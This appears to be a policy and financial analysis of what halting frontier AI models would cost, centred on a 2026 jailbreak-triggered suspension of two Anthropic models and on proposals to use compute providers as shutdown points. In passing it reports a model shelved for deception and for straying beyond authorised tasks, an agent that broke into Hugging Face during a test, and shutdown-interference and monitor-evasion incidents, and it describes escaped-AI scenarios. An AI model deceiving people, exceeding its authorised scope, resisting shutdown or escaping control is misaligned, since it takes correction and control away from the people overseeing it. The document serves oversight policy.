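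Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for this method. But she was largely right about the loss of usefulness, as Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### How the models came back

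Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials almost daily. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which most experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly discussing a compromise that included a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

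Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and allowing listed organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

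The government thus restored Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models. They could check a list of a hundred organisations, but they could not vet Fable 5's users, who could be anyone.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained it soon afterwards, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Cloud customers therefore seem to have waited a little longer than Anthropic's direct customers, although all had lost the model on the same night.

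In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Many of these promises extended work it was already doing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argued that the terms of the settlement still needed scrutiny.

Anthropic also began drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on added ability but fairly high on ease of discovery. Such a score would give officials more information than a phone call. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are Anthropic's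 three main hosts and also its competitors, would have helped write a standard that might be used to decide when its models have to stop.

The June order may also have made formal orders less necessary. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, calling the step temporary. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to treat such a request much like an order. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

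### What the halt cost

Anthropic has not published a separate figure for the cost of the halt, but its accounts suggest that the company could easily afford it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, which included nearly all of the halt. The company lost $567 million in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was back on sale, but Rijo attributes that loss to about $5 billion of short-term computing costs.

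Those results don't show how much Fable 5 would have earned. It was on sale for less than four days before the halt, and even without the halt, it could have been on sale for only about three weeks of the quarter. Few customers had time to build products around it. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier, so Anthropic probably kept much of the revenue and could use the same chips to serve other models. Halting every Claude model would cost Anthropic far more because it would still owe its minimum commitments.

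Investors had to guess at the risk. Both before and after the government lifted the controls, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth in 90 days. Its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It also moved its central forecast for the share listing from December to November. These are only one company's forecasts, but the listing did take place in November and valued Anthropic at roughly $1.1 trillion. That price gives no clear sign that the halt did lasting damage to the company's value.

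Little is public about what customers lost either. Those who had started using Fable 5 had to find every program that called it, switch it to another model and check the results. For most, this probably took a few days at worst. Security teams may have lost more, because Mythos 5 was hard to replace. Axios reported that its removal had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies, but did not say by how much.

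Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it performed worse than before. The stricter classifier could explain some of those complaints, because when a request triggers it, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

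## What Anthropic's compute contracts make a halt cost

The 18-day suspension in June took only two of Anthropic's models off sale, and the company kept earning money from the others. If Anthropic stopped selling all its models, its revenue would fall to almost nothing, but it would still owe its hosts and other suppliers about $191 million a day. It could pay those bills from its reserves for more than a year, but a long halt would be risky because customers can leave at short notice and Anthropic has planned its spending around rapid growth.

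### What Anthropic owes its hosts

Anthropic described its computing contracts in the prospectus, amended several times, for its November 2026 share sale. According to Rijo, the 2 November amendment put the company's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, to be paid over roughly two decades. The table shows the four largest cloud contracts, based on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

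| Host | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Microsoft does the same, or fails to deliver a block of capacity |
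| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed new contracts with Microsoft and Google worth about $10 billion in total up to 2033, according to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026). These are in addition to the sums in the table.

The sums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimum commitments. Google's and Amazon's contracts enforce theirs with a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall. If Tarn, the invented developer, had promised Cloud A at least $10 billion over five years but rented only $8 billion of computing, it would owe the other $2 billion without getting any computing for it.

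A short halt might not lead to a true-up payment. If Google measures spending over the whole contract, Anthropic could stop for three months and make up the missed spending by renting more later. It would have less time to catch up if Google measured each year separately.

Halting Claude would not be a breach by the host, so it would not give Anthropic grounds to cancel any of these three contracts. Zinner notes that the true-ups have some adjustments and exceptions. If one of them covers government orders, a halt that officials ordered would cost Anthropic less than a voluntary one.

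SpaceX's contract differs in that its $120.5 billion is a maximum, which Anthropic will pay only if neither company ends the deal early. The monthly fee will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that rate, SpaceX would collect slightly more in a year than the average annual minimums of Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

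Most of the remaining commitments are for smaller cloud companies, leased chips and data centres. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that someone already has a right to terminate, or that still depend on a condition such as the supplier finding money or getting a permit. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips for 2028 to 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices and delivery.

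These terms protect the hosts from a short halt. Sean calculates that Amazon's minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion in AWS services that customers had ordered but not yet received as of September. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude for three months but kept paying, Amazon would lose its fees from reselling the model but keep its largest source of income from Anthropic. The hosts would have much more reason to worry about a halt long enough that Anthropic might run out of money.

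### The cost of 90 days without sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. It expected to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September, an average of $191 million a day. Its operating costs for the quarter were about $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining costs, such as salaries, were about $5.7 billion, or $62 million a day.

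| | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $184 million | $16.6 billion |
| Commitments due | $191 million | $17.2 billion |
| Other operating costs | $62 million | $5.5 billion |

The halt itself would cost Anthropic the $16.6 billion in lost revenue, minus any savings. The other two figures shouldn't be added to that, because Anthropic owes the commitments and pays its staff whether or not it halts. They show how much cash it would need to get through the 90 days, which is about $22.7 billion.

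The calculation assumes that revenue stops completely, that bills arrive evenly through the year, that Anthropic saves nothing, and that every customer comes back on the 91st day. Changing these assumptions can raise or lower the cost.

Revenue is probably higher now than in the third quarter. It grew by $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third. If it grew by the same amount in the fourth, 90 days without sales would cost about $21.9 billion.

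Anthropic's payments are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that longer-term contracts and leases account for about $45.8 billion of the $69.8 billion. That leaves at most $24 billion for SpaceX, well short of the $37 billion it would charge for a full year at full delivery. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted only the months before it could give up the SpaceX capacity. A halt this winter would fall in those months and cost more per day than the average. By next summer, Anthropic could have given up that capacity, and its bills would be lower.

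Anthropic would save some money during a halt. It would stop paying the cloud marketplaces a fee on each sale, and it could stop renting chips under short-term contracts as each contract ended. Those rentals had cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and it told investors that they were significantly more expensive than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

The least realistic assumption is that all customers would return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that enterprise customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That equals 59 days of revenue at the third-quarter rate, whereas Anthropic's commitments to its hosts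 run for years.

A business that depended on Claude could not wait 90 days for it. Once it had moved to another developer's model, it would have little reason to switch again when Claude returned. If customers responsible for a tenth of revenue never came back, Anthropic would lose about $6.7 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. After two and a half years, the total would exceed what it lost during the halt.

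Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that commit them to minimum spending. Such contracts protect Anthropic if a customer loses interest, but they would probably help less in a halt, because a customer would have a good argument for not paying while Anthropic was refusing to supply the model.

### Cash before and after the share sale

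Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, so it could have paid for a 90-day halt even before it sold shares to the public. The November sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that went to existing shareholders, but Anthropic was selling about 97% of the shares in the 17 November version of the prospectus. If that proportion held in the final sale, the company received about $79 billion before bankers' fees.

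| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $132 billion | About $211 billion |
| Left after a 90-day halt | $109 billion | About $188 billion |
| Time until the money ran out | 17 months | 27 months |

The table doesn't include anything Anthropic has earned or spent since September. The 27-month figure is also too high, because the bills grow. Payments on the longer-term contracts in Anthropic's table of obligations alone rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, and more leases will begin before then. Still, a halt of three or even six months would leave Anthropic with most of its money.

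Anthropic might also be able to borrow. It had $14.8 billion of unused credit, although banks often attach conditions that a company with no revenue might fail to meet. In an unusual arrangement, the chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also finances the rent. According to Rijo, Anthropic can pay with up to $42 billion of notes, which add 9% interest to the debt each year instead of requiring cash. If it postponed $1 billion of rent for two years this way, it would owe about $1.19 billion.

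Google and Amazon would be less dependable sources of funding during a halt because their funding has conditions. Google's revenue targets affect up to $20 billion that Anthropic has not yet drawn. They cover the previous 12 months, so a 90-day halt would remove about a quarter of a year's revenue from the total. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps. Both companies might relax their terms to protect their stakes, but Anthropic could not count on that.

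### What Anthropic could do with idle chips

Anthropic could reduce the cost of a halt if somebody else paid for the chips it was not using. Demand for chips currently seems strong enough for this. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers if the Anthropic deal ended, because frontier computing was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to make this sound easy, since it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic.

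If short-term computing capacity costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, the capacity Anthropic has reserved for years could be worth more to another company than Anthropic pays for it. In principle, Anthropic could rent out its idle chips for a few months and recover most of its costs, or even make a profit.

However, it is unclear whether Anthropic's contracts allow this. A cloud company would normally prefer to find the new customer itself and keep the higher price. More likely, a host would agree to take some chips back for a few months and reduce Anthropic's bill. If hosts took back half the capacity on those terms, Anthropic would save about $8.6 billion over 90 days. Hosts would be more willing to take back Nvidia chips than Trainium chips or TPUs.

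If every frontier developer halted at the same time, hosts would have few other customers for the chips, so Anthropic would recover much less. But it would lose fewer of its own customers, because they would have no better alternative.

In a serving halt, Anthropic could use the idle chips itself. It already runs its research and its services on chips from the same suppliers, so machines that had been serving customers could help train or test the next model. That would make the halt less wasteful, but it could defeat the purpose if the danger came from how fast AI was advancing, because Anthropic would lose its revenue while giving its researchers more computing power. In a full halt, Anthropic would have no use for the chips, so the cost would depend much more on whether hosts would take them back.

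### Halting one model

Stopping a single model costs far less because most customers can switch to older models that run on the same chips, as they could in June. In an invented example, one model brings in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, and customers move 70% of that spending to other Claude models when it is halted. Anthropic would lose 9% of its revenue, or about $1.5 billion over 90 days. It would still owe its hosts the same amount, but it would have 91% of its revenue left to pay them.

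A developer can halt a model most cheaply before releasing it, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

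No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody had to replace it. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, but gave up the extra sales it had expected from October and some of the value of the computing used to train the model. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for an improvement.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer with enormous computing bills will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons, but weaker evidence about more expensive halts. OpenAI could keep using its chips, had another model coming, and would have risked its reputation by releasing a model that deceived its users. The decision would have been much harder if GPT-6.1 Astra had been on sale for six months and provided a third of OpenAI's revenue.

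A developer could also discover that all its models shared the same flaw. It would then have no older model to offer, and the cost of a halt would be much closer to that of stopping all sales.

### SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice

Anthropic has so far been the party deciding to stop, but a host can also end a contract. SpaceX is the host most able to do so, and it is also a competitor. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the sites where Anthropic rents chips.

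The terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX have changed several times since the companies announced it on 6 May 2026. It first covered only Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June, the deal covered about 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites, and neither company could give notice in the first three months.

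Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment because it might need the computing power back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him as saying that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years".

The current terms make Anthropic somewhat safer. Neither side can cancel the two current agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can still leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027 at the earliest.

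SpaceX probably would not have to give a reason for ending the contract. It told the SEC that either company could use the notice clause "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX could end the contract because it wanted the chips for Grok, because another customer offered to pay more, or because Musk had decided that Claude was dangerous. Anthropic could not make SpaceX prove that Claude was unsafe, as Anthropic might if SpaceX had to show a breach of contract.

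The clause lets SpaceX stop hosting Claude, but its 90-day notice period is far too long for an emergency. If SpaceX gave notice because it feared a particular model, Anthropic could keep running that model in Memphis for three more months and use the time to move it elsewhere.

In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and slower service. Anthropic's monthly fee to SpaceX is now about two and a half times as high as it was then. If the cost of moving has grown in proportion, it is now roughly $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic would save $3.1 billion a month in fees, so the larger problem would be finding enough chips.

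SpaceX appears to depend on Anthropic far more than Amazon does, so it would have the most to lose if Anthropic gave notice during a long halt. One customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B, provided $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or 34.5%. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer is Anthropic. Anthropic spent almost the same amount on short-term computing that quarter, which fits the report.

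Anthropic may well be the one to end its contract with SpaceX. It has told investors that it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, since that contract is its most expensive per month and the easiest to end. During a halt, Anthropic would have even more reason to give notice, but it would then need to find replacement chips before it could restart at full scale.

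### Lambda and Nscale have to build first

Anthropic has also signed contracts with two much smaller cloud companies. Lambda, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, is to provide about $35 billion worth of computing. Nscale, based in London, is to provide $45 billion worth over six years from a site in West Virginia, according to eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026).

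Both contracts are for data centres that the companies still have to finish or finance. Lambda has missed a deadline for completing its site, which gives Anthropic the right to cancel the $34.9 billion agreement. Anthropic has said it does not currently intend to do so, 金融界 reported. Earlier in November, it disclosed that the commitment would end if Lambda failed to secure a lease for the building.

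Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to finance its project. If it fails, Anthropic may not get the capacity. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders, and that contracted computing could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if those lenders withdrew. On 25 October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies whose income came only from AI data centres. SpaceX competes with these companies and would benefit if customers doubted them, but Lambda's missed deadline suggests that at least one of them is having trouble borrowing.

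These weaknesses would make a halt cheaper in one respect, because Anthropic could cancel its Lambda contract and would owe Nscale little for a data centre that Nscale never built. But the savings would come too late to help much with a 90-day halt, because Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments by the end of September 2027.

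A halt could also do lasting damage to smaller hosts. Banks lend to a company like Nscale largely because it has a contract with a customer that can pay. If Anthropic had no revenue and no date for restarting, a bank might refuse the loan or charge much more, and construction could stop. Anthropic might then resume selling Claude without the capacity it had expected in 2028. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other income and could keep building, so a halt would probably leave Anthropic more dependent on them.

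### What Anthropic says about slowing down alone

Anthropic can afford a short halt, but it has told investors that it does not want to slow down alone. Its prospectus discusses Pacing the Frontier, a set of proposals for controlling how quickly the most capable models advance. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will adopt the other proposals only if the whole industry does.

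The main argument for this position is that a halt by one company might not make the world much safer. Customers would move to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer, which would use the extra revenue to build its next model. Anthropic would lose money and influence, and a similar danger could appear elsewhere a few months later. The argument is strongest when a halt is meant to slow research in general, and much weaker if Anthropic discovers a dangerous flaw that only Claude has, since withdrawing Claude would remove that danger whatever competitors did.

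Anthropic's business plan also relies on moving quickly. Mowshowitz says the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A full halt would stop that work.

Anthropic's own safety policy may soon test this position. The policy sets extra safety requirements once the company reaches a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic warned on 2 November that it might reach the threshold imminently. Eight days later it told investors that it had, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, and it went ahead with the share sale the following week. Going ahead did not break a promise, because reaching the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop, but it shows that the company thought it could manage the added risk while continuing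 to grow.

### Whether the commitments deter a halt

As long as Anthropic can easily pay its compute commitments, they should not affect its decision about a halt. It owes the money either way, so a halt costs only the revenue it gives up. Once its reserves begin to look too small, however, losing that revenue while still owing the money threatens the company's survival, and its leaders would have to weigh the danger of a model against the danger of bankruptcy.

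The reserves make that outcome unlikely for a halt of up to about six months. A 90-day halt would use about 11% of the money Anthropic had after the share sale, even if the halt saved no money and Anthropic's hosts refused to take back any chips. Anthropic's claim that it cannot slow down alone is therefore mainly about competition, and its computing bills would be a weak reason to leave a dangerous model running for a few more weeks.

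A halt of a year or more would be much harder. The bills would be rising, most customers would have moved, and smaller hosts might have abandoned their projects. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, so returning to its old level of sales after a long halt would not be enough. This warning is not a prediction that Anthropic would refuse to halt, because a company writes a prospectus partly to warn shareholders of everything that could go wrong.

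The commitments probably matter most before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. If tests clearly showed that Claude could help someone cause a disaster, Anthropic would have good financial reasons to halt the model, including lawsuits and the loss of its reputation. If the evidence were ambiguous and Anthropic stopped all sales while it investigated, it would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue with each extra week, and managers could easily persuade themselves that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's share classes protect its leaders from investors who might try to remove them for halting a model, but the company would still have to pay its bills.

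Anthropic could make a halt easier by negotiating terms for one in advance. A host could agree to suspend part of the minimum payments for a few months if Anthropic withdrew its models for safety reasons, and add the same period to the end of the contract. The host would receive the money later and could rent the chips to someone else in the meantime. It would want an independent body to confirm the safety reason, since Anthropic might otherwise use the clause whenever demand was weak. Hosts would probably accept such a clause more readily while chips are scarce and other customers are easy to find.

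## Proposals to make compute providers a shutdown point

Private agreements about a halt would bind only the developer and hosts that signed them. Some researchers and legislators want governments to make hosts help enforce AI rules, much as banks must identify their customers and block illegal payments. This is a form of compute governance, which regulates AI by controlling access to computing power ("compute"). Of the AI-specific laws, bills and draft rules discussed below, only the EU's AI Act is in force, and it makes the developer responsible for withdrawing a model.

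### Why regulators might start with the chips

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than the other things a developer needs. Large amounts of compute are detectable because a data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, since whoever controls the chips can stop others from using them, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a few to supervise.

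In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) agrees that satellite images and power-grid monitoring can find any frontier-scale data centre, but warns that a developer could split its chips among sites too small to attract attention.

Working through hosts could also save regulators effort, because one host usually serves several developers and already has records of which customers use the most chips. Heim and colleagues prefer this approach to relying on chip export controls, since a host can limit or withdraw access at any time, while a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country.

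### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Suppose a government required a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), and the fictional developer Tarn rented chips from Cloud A. As a securer, Cloud A would protect Tarn's model weights from theft. It would also record how many chips Tarn used and for how long, and verify that these records matched what Tarn had told the regulator. If Tarn had no licence, Cloud A would enforce the rule by withholding the chips.

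Cloud A could estimate the size of a run without looking at Tarn's code. If Tarn used 50,000 chips for 60 days, each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips ran at 40% of their capacity, the calculation would be:

50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Tarn would be right at the threshold. If it did half the work on Cloud B, each host would see a run only half that size and have no reason to report it. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to report in a standard form, so that regulators can add up the figures.

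Researchers judged in 2024 that compute providers could probably tell large training runs from large-scale inference, and could measure the compute each used. Providers could also easily suspend a customer's account, and often did. But they could not single out one model on a customer's rented machines without seeing the customer's code or data.

A halt may not last if hosts, in their security role, can't protect the model from theft. Heim and colleagues thought that hosts' ordinary protections would probably stop opportunistic thieves if customers also took precautions, but not skilled attackers with plenty of money and time. A foreign intelligence service could therefore still have a stolen copy after a government had halted every other one.

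### The customer-identification rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department took a first step towards using cloud companies as record keepers. Acting under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, the companies and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

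The Commerce Department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The identification and reporting duties would not have stopped a model by themselves, and they did not cover American customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to any domestic customer with enough compute for frontier training. Officials would then have known which hosts to contact in an emergency. Otherwise, they may have to get this information from the developer.

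Export law now does a small part of what these proposals would do. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips or support to a cloud provider if it knows the provider will use them to train models for Chinese customers. The restriction concerns military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. It gives suppliers a reason to ask who is training which models, but only for customers from a limited group of countries.

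### California's "full shutdown"

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which would have imposed duties on both developers and compute providers. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down the conditions under which it would do so.

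A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version "controlled by a developer". This came close to a full halt because it included the developer's internal use, but it left out stolen copies and weights that other people had downloaded. Lawyers could also have disputed whether Anthropic "controlled" the copy of Claude that AWS operates on Bedrock.

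The developer would have decided when its own conditions for a shutdown were met, although the state's attorney general could have sued it for breaking the law. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model.

The bill's rules for hosts applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of capacity. The bill was therefore aimed at facilities that could train a covered model within weeks. Their operators would have had to assess whether a customer renting that much compute intended to train one. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, they would also have needed to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using for the training.

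Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

The same objection applies to every proposal that relies on hosts, because a host can measure the size of a customer's work much more easily than its danger. Supporters can reply that size need only determine which developers regulators examine, and that testing would then show which models were dangerous. This is a good answer for frontier models, but it doesn't help with a small model designed for biological weapons, which might never use enough chips for a host to notice.

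### Preparing for a worldwide halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses the tools governments would need to jointly halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They see no technological obstacle to tracking new chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls on a whole data centre. They rate software that would monitor or restrict particular AI tasks as far from ready.

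Governments could shut down whole data centers with existing technology, but would struggle to ban training while letting hospitals keep using approved models on the same machines. This broadly agrees with what Heim and colleagues found about suspending accounts. Shutting down a whole data center would harm the public far more than a selective ban, so governments would probably hesitate longer before doing it.

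Barnett and colleagues also consider an emergency in which an AI system has escaped its developer's control. Officials might trace it to a data centre through its internet address and have the operator switch off the machines. If copies had spread to personal computers, a shutdown might be impossible. For that case, the paper suggests researching remedies such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Strict identity checks at cloud companies could help earlier by making it harder for an escaped system to rent more machines.

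*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would deny dangerous training runs the compute they need. Because it covers only training, it would not by itself end the use of existing models.

### The European Commission's recall power

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). "Provider" here means the company that puts the model on the market, usually its developer, not a compute provider.

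The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and the developer discuss possible violations. If those fail, the office can demand documents, test the model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

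The Commission requests these measures under Article 93, but it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with turnover of $50 billion. The AI Act therefore gives the EU a stronger way to stop a model than DORA does.

A withdrawal would halt only the serving of Petrel in Europe. Tarn could still sell the model elsewhere, use it internally and train its successor in the United States.

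### American proposals in 2026

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour its developer or operator did not intend.

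The bill applies to companies that operate a model costing more than $100 million in compute, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. AWS could qualify through its copies of Claude on Bedrock. A host that only rents machines to Anthropic probably would not, because it neither operates nor sells Claude. Owning part of Anthropic wouldn't change this, because the bill combines the revenue of companies under common control, and Amazon's nonvoting shares do not give it control.

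After an order, the company would have to notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, operating data or an inspection. The other proposals lack this check, so a developer that wanted to keep using a model internally could falsely report that it had stopped.

The penalties may be too small to deter a large developer. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, but Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could rationally pay the fine and keep selling, at least until a court intervened. The department could ask the attorney general to sue, which would probably be a stronger threat.

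The bill would also miss some of the incidents that worry its supporters. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only models that companies offer to others. Lawyers might argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agent had entered another company's systems, but the bill still wouldn't cover an unreleased model.

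The department also probably could not have used the bill against Fable 5 in June, because Amazon had found a jailbreak in testing and no covered incident was publicly known. However, the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so officials could still try the method they used then.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic proposal, a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would also supervise the destruction of any AI that matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks. People who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison. The summary doesn't specify a role for compute providers, although the agency would almost certainly need their help to find every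 copy.

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The ban would limit the compute for future models but leave existing models running.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside experts found unacceptably dangerous. But Anthropic would adopt most of the Pacing the Frontier proposals only if its competitors did too.

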